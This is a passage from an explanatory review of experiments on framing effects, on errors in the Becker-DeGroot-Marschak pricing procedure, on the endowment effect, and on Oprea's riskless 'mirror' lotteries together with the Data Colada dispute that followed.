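Mandel also found that the effect appeared only among people who said they had read the number as "at least". But he asked them right after they had chosen. Claus and Walch object that they may have picked a reading that justified their answer, as may also have happened in Dulany and Hilton's study of the Linda problem. An "at least" reading justifies taking the sure program when it is described as saving 200 people and rejecting it when it is described as leaving 400 to die.

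Such justifications could produce Mandel's pattern even if nobody had read the number as "at least" when choosing. Suppose 100 people answer each version, and 70 choose the sure program in the lives-saved version but only 30 do in the deaths version. Afterwards, 80% of the people whose choice would be justified by an "at least" reading say they read the number that way, and so do half of the others. The table shows how many people in each group chose the sure program.

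| Reported reading | Lives-saved version | Deaths version |
|---|---|---|
| "At least" | 56 of 71 (79%) | 15 of 71 (21%) |
| "Exactly" | 14 of 29 (48%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

In this example, the effect is large among people who say they read the number as "at least" and absent among everyone else, even though how people read the number did not influence anyone's choice.

In 2022, Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about the number. This time, 79% reported an exact reading, and the effect appeared among both them and the others. The delay has a drawback too, since some people may have forgotten how they read the number. Experiments that randomly assign people to different wordings are more informative because participants don't have to remember or report their reading.

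### Telling people about the other 400

The sure program's description, "200 people will be saved," leaves out the other 400, while the gamble's description covers everyone. Mandel completed it by writing either that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, or that 400 would die and 200 would not. With these wordings, only 24% reported an "at least" reading, and the framing effect disappeared.

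Several other studies had also found no effect with complete descriptions, but most of them were small. DeKay tested 1,697 American adults on four problems, which involved a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual descriptions, 24% chose the gamble when the text was about gains and 48% when it was about losses. With complete descriptions, the figures were 25% and 35%. Completing the descriptions cut the effect from 24 percentage points to 10.

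The description of the gamble also affects people's choices. In a 2010 study of environmental problems by Kühberger and Tanner, 30% chose the gamble in the gain version and 61% in the loss version. When the description left out the possibility that nothing would be saved (or, in the loss version, that nothing would be lost), the figures were 52% and 48%. When it mentioned only that possibility, they were 23% and 78%. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues confirmed these findings with 1,119 Chinese participants.

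These results could mean that people read the numbers in incomplete descriptions as "at least", or that they respond to how good or bad a description sounds. "200 people will be saved" contains only good news and "400 people will die" only bad news, while a complete description contains both. DeKay notes that the two explanations can make the same predictions for many of these problems.

DeKay tested whether an "at least" reading could explain the effect in some of his comparisons. Converted to the original problem's numbers, one group read that 400 people "will not be saved" under the sure program, and another read that 400 "will die". Both groups read only about the gamble's chance of saving everyone. Adding "at least" to 400 gives the same outcome in both wordings, so that reading should not make the groups choose differently. Yet 62% of the first group chose the gamble, compared with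 82% of the second. DeKay found significant effects in seven of the nine comparisons in which both versions mentioned the same parts of the outcome.

*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports how 1,000 Americans answered a version of the problem about relaxing COVID restrictions in the fall of 2020. The gap between the lives-saved and deaths versions was only about 5 points and not statistically significant. The lives-saved version said that one option would save "200 of those 600 people", which may have reminded readers of the other 400. Gaines doubts that this was the main reason for the small gap, because the answers to the deaths version differed most from the 1981 results.

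Gaines had expected the pandemic to make people think harder about the choice. But the gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, compared with 6 among those who did not. The larger gap was not significant in such a small group, but it is no evidence that involvement removes the effect. Gaines also collected 11 other estimates from 2020. All were smaller than the original effect, but most were at least as large as the one 36 research teams found in a 2014 replication, which was a little over half the original size.

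### What a choice of words reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2008), in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, defend participants without assuming that they misread the problem. A participant who reads "400 people will die" learns the number of deaths and also that someone chose to describe the outcome that way. If speakers choose their words differently in different situations, a listener can learn something about the situation from the wording, which they call information leakage.

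In one experiment, participants had a full cup and an empty one. They were asked to pour half the water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full than those asked for a half-full cup. The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but "half-empty" suggests that the cup used to be full.

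Another experiment measured how speakers choose their words. Participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if only one side of the die was black, but only 36% did so if five sides were. Suppose a listener thinks that both dice are equally likely and hears "black came up three out of six times". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the die has only one black side is

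0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If the speaker mentions white instead, the probability is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21, so the speaker's choice of words gives the listener evidence.

This can justify some framing effects. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment described as having an 80% survival rate than one described as having a 20% mortality rate. Speakers are more likely to mention mortality when it is higher than usual, so a patient who does not know the usual rate has some reason to take a mention of mortality as a bad sign. Sher and McKenzie therefore revise the rule so that two descriptions must lead to the same choice only if they convey the same information, including whatever listeners can infer from the speaker's choice between them.

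It is less clear that this defense works for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of both programs, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If the committee initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker prefers the sure program, hearing "saved" should raise that to 63%, and "die" should lower it to 27%.

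However, these speakers usually mentioned both lives saved and deaths when they described the gamble, whereas the original problem describes both programs in the same terms. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether information leakage is important in problems of this type. Participants in the disease problem also need the information less than the patient does, because they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while the patient doesn't know what survival rate is normal. The speaker's preference gives participants a reason to change their choice only if they treat it as advice.

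Claus and Walch's study offers some indirect support for the idea that people respond to a speaker's attitude. In a second experiment, the sure option was described either by how many people would be saved ("up to" or "at most" 200) or by how many would die ("up to" or "at most" 400). Both phrases set a maximum. If no more than 400 people die, at least 200 survive, so the sure option should look better in the deaths version. With "at most", more people did choose it there (56%, against 42% in the lives-saved version), but with "up to", fewer did (45% against 59%). "Up to 200 people will be saved" sounds hopeful, while "at most 200" sounds disappointed. Claus and Walch think the phrases draw attention to different parts of the outcome, but add that people may also be inferring what the speaker wants them to do.

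### What each defense would excuse

If a participant took "200" and "400" as minimums, her choices may have been consistent, and the researcher has not shown a bias. She may still have misread the text. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, argues that people should read a number as "at least" only if that is what it means in the context. Mandel's defense also does not apply to people who read the numbers as exact and would still switch, and the experiments with "exactly" and with training suggest there are many of them.

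Information leakage might excuse these people too, because someone who writes "exactly 200 people will be saved" has still chosen the word "saved". It would not excuse anyone who knew that the wording was arbitrary. Kühberger points out that descriptions are fully equivalent only if nobody has chosen between them for a reason, for example because the choice was random. Researchers could use complete descriptions with exact numbers and tell participants that a coin toss had decided the wording. If a framing effect remained among people who understood this, neither information leakage nor the "at least" reading could explain it.

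## A card worth two dollars: valuations under a misunderstood pricing rule

In the disease problem, nobody knows which program a participant would have chosen if she had read the numbers correctly, so researchers struggle to tell a misreading from a preference. Economists can avoid this by asking people to price something whose value everyone knows, such as a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. Anyone who prices it at $3 has made a mistake. The procedure that led to the mistake may also distort the prices people put on mugs or lottery tickets, which have no known value to check against.

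### How the procedure works

Economists often measure what an object is worth to someone with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, named after the three researchers who proposed it in 1964. For a seller, it has four steps:

1. She states the lowest price at which she would sell.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random from a range.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells and receives the drawn price.
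4. If the drawn price is lower, she keeps the object.

A buyer states the highest price she would pay, and buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than that.

The seller's own figure determines whether she sells, but not the price she gets, so she gains nothing by haggling. The table shows what the owner of a $2 card ends up with.

| Drawn price | She asks $1.50 | She asks $2 | She asks $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
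| $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.75 | $1.75 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |

Asking $3 costs her 50 cents when the drawn price is $2.50, because she keeps a $2 card that she could have sold for $2.50. Asking $1.50 costs her 25 cents when the drawn price is $1.75, because she sells the card for less than it is worth to her. Asking $2 is never worse than asking anything else, whatever the drawn price, so economists call the other offers dominated. It is her best offer whether she dislikes risk or enjoys it.

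However, small mistakes cost participants little. If all prices between 0 and M are equally likely, a seller who asks b for a card worth v loses (b − v)²/2M on average. With prices up to $4, asking $2.50 for the $2 card costs about 3 cents on average, and asking $3 costs 12.5 cents. A participant who finds the rule confusing therefore has little financial reason to work it out.

### What people asked for the card

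Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, gave the task to 245 students in class. Each student received a card worth $2, wrote an offer on the front, and then removed tape on the back to reveal the drawn price. The highest possible price varied between $4 and $8. Drichoutis and Nayga (2019), in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load*, report that only 16.7% of the students made an offer within 5 cents of $2. When the students repeated the task after seeing how the first round turned out, 31.1% did. The offers were too high on average and depended on the highest possible price.

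If the students had been selling mugs, an economist might have concluded that a mug's value to its owner depends on the range of prices she has in mind, or that people overvalue what they own. Neither conclusion makes sense for a card that anyone can exchange for $2. Cason and Plott warn that mistakes of this kind can "masquerade" as unusual preferences. A handbook chapter, *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, also reports that sellers' prices tend to depend on the upper limit of the range, and warns that studies with limits far above what a real buyer would pay may have mismeasured sellers' values.

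### Did they think they would get what they asked?

Cason and Plott argue that many students mistook the task for a first-price auction, in which a successful seller receives her own asking price. Some students did say that they should be paid what they had asked. Under that rule, asking $2 for a $2 card is pointless, since the seller ends up with $2 whether or not she sells. She should ask for more and accept a smaller chance of a sale. If she asks b and all prices up to M are equally likely, she sells with probability 1 − b/M, so her average payoff is

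v × b/M + b × (1 − b/M).

Under this misreading, the expected payoff is highest at b = (v + M)/2, so the best offer for a $2 card is $3 when prices go up to $4, and $5 when they go up to $8. The misreading would explain both why the students asked too much and why the price range affected their offers.

But random responding would also make offers rise with the range. Students who picked an amount at random between zero and the upper limit would ask $2 on average when the limit was $4, and $4 when it was $8. Cason and Plott concluded from the pattern of offers that the errors were not simply random and came from misunderstanding the rule, though they acknowledged that students could have misunderstood it in many other ways.

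In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the original result. Only 7.9% of their participants came within 5 cents of the card's value in the first round, and 13.5% in the second. They then added a real first-price auction. Someone who mistakes the procedure for a first-price auction should behave the same way in both tasks and do well in the real auction. When participants saw both tasks side by side, they treated them as the same, despite a warning that they were different. Even so, Bull and colleagues concluded that this one misreading could not explain the errors and that people must have had other misconceptions too, since those who overlook the difference between the two pricing rules may not have understood either.

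Drichoutis and Nayga tested the explanation on 269 students in Athens with a card worth €5 and prices up to €8. The best offer was €5 under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and €6.50 in a first-price auction. Each student faced only one of these and had to remember either one letter or six while deciding. If the auction is easier to understand, the students remembering six letters, who had less attention to spare, should mistake the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure for an auction more often.

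Among students who used the procedure and had only one letter to remember, 15% of offers were within 4% of €5 and 2% were within 4% of €6.50. Picking amounts at random would have put 5% and 6.5% of offers in those two bands, so these students showed no sign of aiming for €6.50, the best offer in an auction. With six letters to remember, 5% of offers were near €5, the same as chance, and 11% were near €6.50. When Drichoutis and Nayga fitted statistical models to all the offers, they found no evidence of the misreading, even though 11% is above chance. The choices of students with six letters to remember were best described as random. Allowing for dislike of risk, which lowers the best offer in an auction, did not change these results. The extra letters mainly affected students who did worse on a test of abstract reasoning.

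These results show that most untrained people fail to state a value they know, and that the error can depend on the price range even when no preference is involved. It remains unclear what most people think the rule is.

### The price of owning a mug

Owners usually ask more for an object than buyers offer for it, a pattern called the endowment effect. In experiments from 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave objects such as coffee mugs to randomly chosen participants and found this effect. Under standard economic theory, the two prices for such a cheap object should be about the same. Kahneman and his colleagues explained the difference by loss aversion, the idea that losing something matters more to people than gaining it.

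But people could also produce this gap by treating the pricing task as a negotiation, in which sellers start high and buyers start low.

*The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) tested this by combining all the precautions earlier researchers had taken. Participants were anonymous, and the experimenter used worked examples to explain why asking too much or offering too little could only hurt them. Sellers learned to start from a high price and lower it until they no longer cared whether they kept the object or got the money. Buyers learned to start from one cent and work upward. In one version, participants also completed 14 paid practice rounds with lottery tickets before they priced the mug. After this training, Plott and Zeiler found no gap between sellers' and buyers' prices.

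Their samples were small. In a version where the mug came before the lottery rounds, 14 buyers offered $7.88 on average and 12 sellers asked $5.71. This is the reverse of an endowment effect, but with so few people, a real one could easily have gone undetected.

The training may also have influenced the answers. After participants wrote down a price for the mug, Plott and Zeiler asked them to consider whether it was their true value and let them change it. When other researchers repeated this step with 53 people, buyers first offered $2.59 on average and sellers asked $4.87. After the reminder, the averages were $3.12 and $4.22. Nearly everyone who changed their price moved it in the direction the training had suggested, buyers up and sellers down. The gap shrank by half and was no longer quite statistically significant. The reminder may have helped people find their true value or pushed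 them past it. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because nobody knows what a mug is worth to a particular person.

### The lottery tickets

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's participants had also priced the lottery tickets, and that those unpublished data did contain a gap. They repeated the experiment with 100 people and again found no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. If training removes the gap by teaching people the pricing rule, it would be expected to remove the gap for lotteries too.

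In their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) said that the lottery rounds were only practice and that they had never meant to claim otherwise. They conceded that two sentences in their original abstract could mislead a reader. They also argued that the lottery prices were full of mistakes. Four of the tickets guaranteed a fixed sum, such as 20 pence, so their true value was known, as with the $2 card. Depending on the ticket, 19% to 28% of Isoni and colleagues' participants gave it a price that no one who understood the rule would give, compared with 3% to 5% in Plott and Zeiler's own experiment.

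This comparison suggests that hands-on training helps people understand the procedure, but it also creates a problem for Plott and Zeiler. Almost all of their participants priced the certain tickets correctly but still showed a gap on the uncertain ones, so misunderstanding the pricing rule is unlikely to have caused that gap. Isoni and colleagues' participants made many more mistakes, yet showed no gap for mugs.

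Plott and Zeiler suggested that people misunderstood the lotteries themselves. In Isoni and colleagues' data, 7.3% of sellers' prices for the larger lotteries were as high as the best possible prize or higher, compared with 3.8% of buyers' prices. And 14% of buyers' prices were as low as the worst prize or lower, compared with 1.8% of sellers'. A seller who asks for the top prize acts as if she were sure to win it. Plott and Zeiler conjectured that being a seller makes people expect the high prize, and being a buyer makes them expect the low one. They found that the gap between selling and buying prices shrank considerably when they excluded people who gave such extreme prices. But this is weak evidence, since removing the highest selling prices and the lowest buying prices will narrow the gap whatever caused it.

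The training may not have been what removed the gap for mugs, because Isoni and colleagues also found no gap when they used a procedure modeled on the 1990 experiments. They suggested that participants spent more freely because they had just received a cash fee for showing up. Plott and Zeiler answered that one experiment with their training had found no gap without such a fee, and that a different experiment had added a fee to the 1990 procedure and still found a gap. They also noted that Isoni and colleagues had never reproduced the original gap and so could not say what had made it disappear.

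### People who understand the rule

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate the mug result with the same kind of training and practice, but found that sellers asked more than buyers offered. The gap also appeared among participants who had never made a dominated choice in the practice rounds. They got the same result with USB sticks instead of mugs. All three teams that used this training found a gap for lotteries, but only Fehr and colleagues found one for mugs.

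An experiment at the University of Zurich tested more directly whether the gap appears only when people misunderstand the rule. Each of the 139 students was either a buyer or a seller throughout. They first traded a card worth 8.50 Swiss francs and then a box of chocolates. They marked whether they would trade at each of 21 listed prices, instead of naming a price themselves, and calculated what they would end up with at each one. This let the researchers identify the 81 students who had priced the card correctly and got every calculation right on the first try. The table shows average prices in francs.

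| | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card worth 8.50, all students | 8.43 | 9.01 | 0.58 |
| Chocolates, all students | 4.78 | 8.62 | 3.84 |
| Chocolates, students who passed every check | 4.63 | 7.65 | 3.02 |
| Chocolates, all other students | 5.00 | 9.91 | 4.91 |

About 70% of the students priced the card correctly, far more than in Cason and Plott's experiment. The Zurich standard was looser, since anyone who switched between 8 and 9 francs counted as correct. But allowing a 50-cent margin in Cason and Plott's data raises the success rate only to 23%, so the looser standard can't explain most of the improvement, which probably came from the list and the calculations.

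Among students who had shown three times that they understood the rule, sellers still asked far more for the chocolates than buyers would pay. The gap was larger among the other students, mostly because the sellers asked more, though that difference was only marginally significant. Confusion about the rule probably widens the endowment effect, but the effect also occurs without it.

### Is the remaining gap a bias?

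People who understand the rule may still have good reasons to ask more as sellers than they would offer as buyers. Plott and Zeiler point out that receiving an object can change what it is worth. If the experimenter announces that the mug is a gift, a seller has to decide whether to give up a present in front of the giver, while a buyer is only deciding about a mug. They call such added value an enhancement. Someone who prices a present above an ordinary mug violates no rule of rational choice. However, almost any gap between selling and buying prices outside the laboratory could be explained by some enhancement that nobody observed. Plott and Zeiler admit this, and add that loss aversion is just as hard to refute there, because one can always assume a suitable starting point from which people count their losses.

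*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, tested the loss-aversion account by asking 4,000 adults from the general American population to price lottery tickets for real money. The survey found the usual gap between selling and buying prices, but people's gaps had little to do with how averse they were to losses when they chose between risky prospects. Loss aversion is therefore a doubtful explanation of the gap for lotteries, though the survey did not test mugs or chocolates.

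Selling and buying prices were also, at best, weakly correlated. An earlier paper from the same project, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated than You Think* (2017), found a slightly negative correlation among 3,000 adults. If each person had a single value for the ticket and just added a markup when selling, those who asked the most should also have offered the most.

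Both prices were strongly related to other measures of people's attitudes to risk, which would be unlikely if the prices were mostly noise. Random errors from careless answers can weaken the correlation between the two prices, but the two questions also seem to measure partly different things. A researcher who wants to know who values a lottery ticket most will therefore get one ranking by asking people for their selling price and another by asking for their buying price, and neither ranking is obviously the right one.

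## Lotteries without risk: preferences or confusion?

People differ in how much they like or dislike risk, so a lottery ticket has no correct price, and it is hard to say whether an odd price is a mistake. The economist Ryan Oprea avoided this problem by asking people to price prospects that looked like lotteries but paid a fixed sum. As with the $2 card, any price other than that sum was an error. His participants' errors closely resembled the best-known pattern in research on risk, and he concluded that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of the task. His critics replied that many participants had not understood what they were pricing.

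### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory explains the disease problem by people's tendency to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. This tendency holds when the gain or loss is likely and reverses when it is unlikely, a combination called the fourfold pattern.

| Prospect | Average result | What people typically do | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | Win $2.50 | Value it at more than $2.50 | Seek it |
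| 90% chance of winning $25 | Win $22.50 | Accept less than $22.50 instead | Avoid it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | Lose $2.50 | Pay more than $2.50 to escape it | Avoid it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | Lose $22.50 | Refuse to pay $22.50 to escape it | Seek it |

Prospect theory attributes the pattern mainly to probability weighting, in which people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Someone who treats 10% as 15% will pay up to $3.75 for a 10% chance of winning $25, or to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25. If she treats 90% as 80%, she will accept $20 in place of a 90% chance of winning $25.

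### The same boxes with and without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes held $25 and the other 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was inside. Under the other rule, it opened all the boxes and paid the average, so this set always paid $2.50. Oprea called the riskless version a mirror of the lottery. Both versions used the same boxes, and people had to combine the same information to price them.

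Participants priced the boxes using a list, as in the Zurich experiment. In each row, they chose between the boxes and a sure amount, which changed by a dollar from row to row.

If the fourfold pattern expressed people's tastes for risk, it should have disappeared in the mirrors, which involve no risk. Among the 184 participants in the main version, it was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The median difference between a participant's answers to a lottery and to its mirror was zero in every task. People whose answers were further from the correct price in mirrors also tended to be further from the average payoff in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors. Loss aversion also appeared in mirrors, at about 80% of its usual strength.

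Oprea argues that the pattern comes from shortcuts people use because working out what a set of boxes is worth takes effort. Describing the sets with 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Students who got more training and five times the usual payments showed a weaker pattern in both lotteries and mirrors.

One of Oprea's additional experiments replaced the price list with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The pattern still appeared in both lotteries and mirrors, but switching procedures changed people's prices about four times as much as removing the risk did.

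### Signs of confusion

Uri Simonsohn reanalyzed the data with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu in 2025 and described the results on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four questions about a lottery before pricing the lotteries, and the same four about its mirror before pricing the mirrors. In the example, half the boxes held $16 and half were empty. The chance of receiving $16 is 50% in the lottery but zero in the mirror, which always pays $8. Three quarters of participants got at least one of the eight questions wrong on their first try.

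The other quarter behaved as prospect theory predicts. Their median price for each mirror equaled its payout, while their median prices for lotteries showed the fourfold pattern.

Simonsohn and his colleagues also counted how many participants priced a worse prospect above a better one, such as 10% of $25 above 90% of $25. They found this error, which no taste for risk can justify, in 21% of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who had answered all eight questions correctly, the figure was 12.4%, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

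They suggest that some people mistook the mirrors for lotteries and priced them accordingly, while others were confused or had stopped paying attention. If they are right, Oprea tried to show that a supposed preference was a product of the task using evidence that was itself an artifact of how the valuations were elicited.

### How guessing imitates the pattern

People who mistake a mirror for a lottery will price the two alike, but it is less obvious why random answers should produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose that 30% of participants pick prices at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50, and that everyone else prices the mirrors correctly. The mean price for the mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50. The same calculation for the other mirrors, with random prices between −$25 and $0 for losses, gives the following results.

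| Mirror | True value | Mean price | What the mean seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a $25 gain | $2.50 | $5.50 | Risk seeking |
| 90% of a $25 gain | $22.50 | $19.50 | Risk aversion |
| 10% of a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$5.50 | Risk aversion |
| 90% of a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$19.50 | Risk seeking |

All four parts of the pattern appear, although nobody in the example has any attitude to risk or weights probabilities wrongly. If a share q of participants guess, the mean price of a fraction p of a $25 gain will be off by

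25 × q × (1/2 − p).

Guessing raises the mean price when the fraction p is below one half and lowers it when p is above one half. Probability weighting would have much the same effect, raising the price of unlikely gains and lowering the price of likely ones.

The median is much less sensitive to guessing. In the example, 3% of answers fall below $2.50 and 27% above it, so the middle answer is still $2.50. Simonsohn and his colleagues relied on medians for this reason, but Oprea objects in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (2025) that medians hide what a large minority does. Among people who had answered every question correctly, the mean prices of mirrors still departed significantly from their true values in the direction of the pattern. About three quarters of individual errors went in that direction.

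The means show that some people in this group made errors, but guessing could account for the direction of those errors. If people picked prices uniformly at random between $0 and $25, 90% of the prices would be above $2.50. Across the eight prospects that Oprea used to measure the fourfold pattern, an average of 82.5% of such guesses would err in the direction that prospect theory predicts. So a figure of three quarters, which also includes the loss-aversion tasks, is not evidence that people shared a particular shortcut. Guessing can also explain the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since someone who clicks carelessly in one half of an experiment will probably do so in the other.

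In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea argues that mirrors were designed to measure this behavior. If people tend to choose near the middle of the list because valuing the boxes properly is too much work, they probably do the same with lotteries, and then their prices are little guide to their tastes for risk. Simonsohn accepts that such errors can produce the same pattern and that experimenters have paid too little attention to them. But he thinks Oprea's experiment was far more confusing than earlier ones, so it cannot show how much error those contained.

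The counts of people who priced a worse prospect above a better one support Simonsohn, at least on pure guessing. Someone who guesses both prices will get them in the wrong order about half the time. If careful people rarely make this mistake, an error rate of 3% means at most about 6% of participants were guessing, and a rate of 21% means at most about 42% were. By the formula above, having 6% of participants guess would raise the mean price of the $2.50 prospect by only 60 cents, while having 42% guess would raise it by $4.20.

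However, counting reversals misses milder errors. A participant who prices the $2.50 mirror at $8 and the $22.50 mirror at $17 ranks them correctly, but both prices are too close to the middle. Earlier studies may have included many such participants.

### Choosing instead of pricing

Simonsohn recommends a simpler question, such as whether people would rather have $2.50 for sure or a 10% chance of $25. Guessing then pulls the result toward an even split. Suppose that 70% of attentive people prefer the gamble in that question, but only 30% prefer a 90% chance of $25 to a sure $22.50. If 30% of all participants guess, the observed shares will be 64% and 36%. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 28, so guessing makes the pattern look weaker instead of creating it.

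George Wu ran an experiment of this kind with both lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, people were more willing to take a risk for an unlikely gain than for a likely one with lotteries, as prospect theory predicts, but not with mirrors. Guessing cannot explain this difference between lotteries and mirrors. The lottery choices did not fit the theory perfectly, though, because only about half of the participants took the 10% gamble, when a majority would be expected to.

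Another experiment points the other way. Oprea cites a 2023 study in which Ferdinand Vieider found that people's choices between two options were nearly identical for mirrors and lotteries. This could be because people use similar shortcuts for both. But their choices would also match if they mistook the mirrors for lotteries, because a simpler answer format does not help someone who has misunderstood the payment rule.

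Guessing can also distort comparisons between groups, even when people only have to choose. *When kids pick between gambles* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of 2,204 Chinese fifth graders. IQ and personality affected the children's choices mainly by changing how noisy their decisions were and how often they guessed. Accounting for this reversed the conventional finding about gender and risk aversion. If one group guesses more than another, the two can seem to differ in risk attitudes when they differ only in how carefully they answer.

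### What a missed question shows

Oprea also disputes that three quarters of his participants were confused. He included the questions to teach the payment rules, not to test who understood them. Participants had to retry each question until they got it right and gained nothing by being right the first time, so some may have clicked quickly and let the software correct them.

The errors partly support him. The share of people making a mistake fell by more than half over the course of the mirror questions. Only 46% of the wrong answers about mirrors were ones that someone who mistook the mirror for a lottery would give, and only 10% of participants gave such an answer to all three questions that could reveal this confusion.

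Requiring all eight answers to be correct is also a strict standard. If every participant had an independent 84% chance of getting each question right, only about 25% would make no mistakes (0.84⁸). So 75% of participants could fail even if they understood most of what they read. The actual errors were less evenly spread, however, and people who made more of them were also more likely to price a worse prospect above a better one.

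However, getting the last question right does not prove that someone has understood. The last mirror question was very similar to the first, and the correct answer to both was 0%, so a participant could have remembered the answer without understanding why it was correct. Better evidence comes from Oprea's student sample, whose error rates remained low over 12 further questions.

Keeping only the people who pass a check creates another problem, because they are unlikely to be typical. Those who answered everything correctly on the first try probably worked harder than the rest. If the fourfold pattern comes from avoiding effort, as Oprea believes, such people should show less of it even when everyone understands the rules. We therefore cannot infer from their accurate prices for mirrors how the other three quarters would have priced them without the confusion.

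Oprea has some evidence that the questions measured effort. People who made more mistakes on them showed a stronger pattern in lotteries as well as in mirrors. Carelessness can explain both results, but mistaking a mirror for a lottery can't, since it would not change how anyone prices an actual lottery. The same evidence also supports Simonsohn's view that careless answers produced much of the pattern in this experiment.

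### Explaining the task better

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by helping all participants understand the task instead of dropping those who don't. Li, Liu, Niu and Wang reran Oprea's experiment in 2025 with instructions read aloud. Wu (2025) reports that more than 90% of their participants priced the mirrors correctly. In a second version without spoken instructions, 61% did, and the difference between lotteries and mirrors was smaller. With spoken instructions, mean lottery prices followed prospect theory while mean mirror prices matched the mirrors' true values, so this result does not depend on using medians. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that two other patterns in risky choice weakened sharply in riskless tasks once people were not confused.

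These results are strong evidence that confusion caused much of what Oprea found in mirrors. They are weaker evidence about lotteries. Oprea pointed out in his original paper that telling people the average payoff would help them much more with mirrors than with lotteries. A mirror's value is simply its average payoff, but someone pricing a lottery also has to decide how much the risk matters to her. Clear instructions might therefore remove the mistakes in mirrors but leave similar mistakes in lotteries.

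It is hard to explain the payment rule without doing part of the task for the participant. *Clearing up confusion without biasing the subject*, a 2026 project, tries to do this with a chatbot that answers questions about Oprea's task. The chatbot is allowed to say that the computer opens all 100 boxes and pays the average, but not to tell participants to add up the amounts in the boxes and divide by 100, because working out what a set of boxes is worth is the effort Oprea wanted to study. So far, the project has tested the chatbot only on language models playing difficult participants.

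Simonsohn and his colleagues also propose estimating how much of the pattern is real by subtracting people's errors in mirrors from their deviations in lotteries. Oprea replies that this leaves little of the pattern, even among the participants who seem most sophisticated. But the subtraction works only if people make the same errors in both tasks. If the mirrors confused people more than the lotteries did, as the comprehension questions suggest, it removes too much of the pattern.

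### Did prospect theory ever claim that the pattern was rational?

Peter Wakker (2025) raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that riskless prospects can produce the same errors as risky ones, although he thinks showing this convincingly will take more careful experiments. But he denies that such errors count against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from the standard theory of rational choice must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based their ideas partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, none of which involves risk. Finding similar distortions in mirrors would therefore support their account.

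Wakker traces the misunderstanding to the word "preference". Economists generally use it for whatever people's choices reveal, including their mistakes. Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses it only for the ranking that reflects a person's own interests. When he writes that the pattern comes from mistakes "rather than true risk preferences", readers who take the word in its usual sense will think he has refuted prospect theory. Wakker says that in Oprea's sense, the claim repeats what Kahneman and Tversky had already said.

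Oprea concedes much of this in a short reply. He says that prospect theory has always been a description of behavior, and that researchers have long disagreed about whether it describes tastes or shortcuts. He sees his experiment as evidence for shortcuts. This claim is more modest than the one many readers took from the paper, but it still depends on how much of the pattern in the mirror results came from people who misunderstood the mirrors.

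Oprea and Wakker are closer on what to do about the pattern. Oprea thinks policymakers should not treat it as part of what people want. In 2001, Wakker and two colleagues proposed using prospect theory to remove such distortions from people's stated preferences. Any such correction requires a good estimate of the distortion's size. An estimate from a price list on which some people guessed will be too large, and applying it to someone who answered carefully will introduce an error.

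## Response scales: erratic damage awards and exaggerated population shares

Someone can have a clear opinion and still struggle to put a number on it. A juror may be sure that one company behaved worse than another but have no idea whether the worse one should pay $1 million or $10 million. Her award may then be close to arbitrary, even though her judgment of the two companies is not. Similarly, a person who rightly believes that a group is small may struggle to say what percentage of the population it makes up.

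### Outrage in points and in dollars

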